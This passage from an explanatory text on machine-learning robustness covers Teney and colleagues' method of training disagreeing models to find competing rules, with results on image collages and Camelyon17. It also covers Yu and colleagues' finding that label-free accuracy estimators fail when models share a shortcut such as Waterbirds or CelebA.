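The same paper proposes finding the competing rules first and choosing between them afterwards. The method trains several copies of a model on the same data, all of which have to predict the labels well. For each pair of copies f₁ and f₂, it adds the penalty

cos²( ∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x) ),

where ∇f(x) is the slope of the output with respect to each part of the input. The penalty is zero when the two slopes are at right angles, so that a small change to the input that moves one output most leaves the other alone.

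In the coin example, the slopes are the weights. The models (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) both fit the data and are at right angles, so the method could return one model that uses the coin and another that uses the wall. But (−2, 1) and (1/7, 2/7) also meet both conditions, and each uses both the coin and the wall, so disagreement alone doesn't guarantee meaningful rules.

Images pose a serious problem because they have thousands of pixels, and the copies of the model can satisfy the penalty by each relying on a few isolated ones. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. Learning which changes are natural requires unlabelled images, ideally of the kind the model will be used on.

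They tested this on collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle, all four of which predicted the label in training. The tests made only one part informative at a time. These are the accuracies in per cent of the best model for each part:

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 models, disagreement penalty only | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
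| 8 models, both penalties and fine-tuning | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained directly on each test's distribution | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

An ordinarily trained network relied on the digit and did no better than guessing when only the house number or the vehicle was informative. Eight models were enough to recover nearly everything that could be learned about all four parts.

On Camelyon17, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained 12 versions of the last layer in this way. With further steps, including combining the features of good models, the best result at the test hospital was 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

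All these figures assume that somebody picks the best model using test labels, but not many labels are needed. When the team set aside 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracies on that sample correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracies on the rest. A person could also inspect what each model responds to, much as someone picked the right reward from two candidates for Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent. Forcing the models to disagree reduces the help needed, since one labelled picture of a coin without a wall is enough to separate (1, 0) from (0, 1/3).

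Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say of their own benchmark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect a few labelled cartoons.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels from the new setting may be unavailable or slow to arrive, but unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from them. If a model gets 90% of the validation examples right, one method finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those examples. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 70% of the new inputs, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method trains several models and measures how often they agree.

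Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They checked whether each method put the models in the right order, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for an exactly reversed one. The third method in this table compares the mix of labels that a model predicts for the new data with the mix in the validation data:

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Mix of predicted labels |
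| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |

The predictions were good where in-distribution accuracy was already a good guide, but failed where the models relied on a shortcut. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the third method ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order. Another method did well on Waterbirds, scoring 0.83, but scored −0.75 on a set of chest X-rays. A developer without labels couldn't know which case applied.

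Yu and colleagues think overconfidence is the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies a blond man as not blond, so its confidence gives no warning. Agreement between models also gives no warning when they have all learned the same shortcut. These methods replace labels with the assumption that models are less confident or disagree where they are wrong, and a shared shortcut makes that assumption false.

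The exact figures for the three datasets with known shortcuts are uncertain, because each dataset had only 30 models and fairly small test groups. But a further experiment supports the explanation. When Yu and colleagues divided PACS by type of object, which produces subgroups without a strong shortcut, the confidence method scored between 0.74 and 0.88 in every subgroup.
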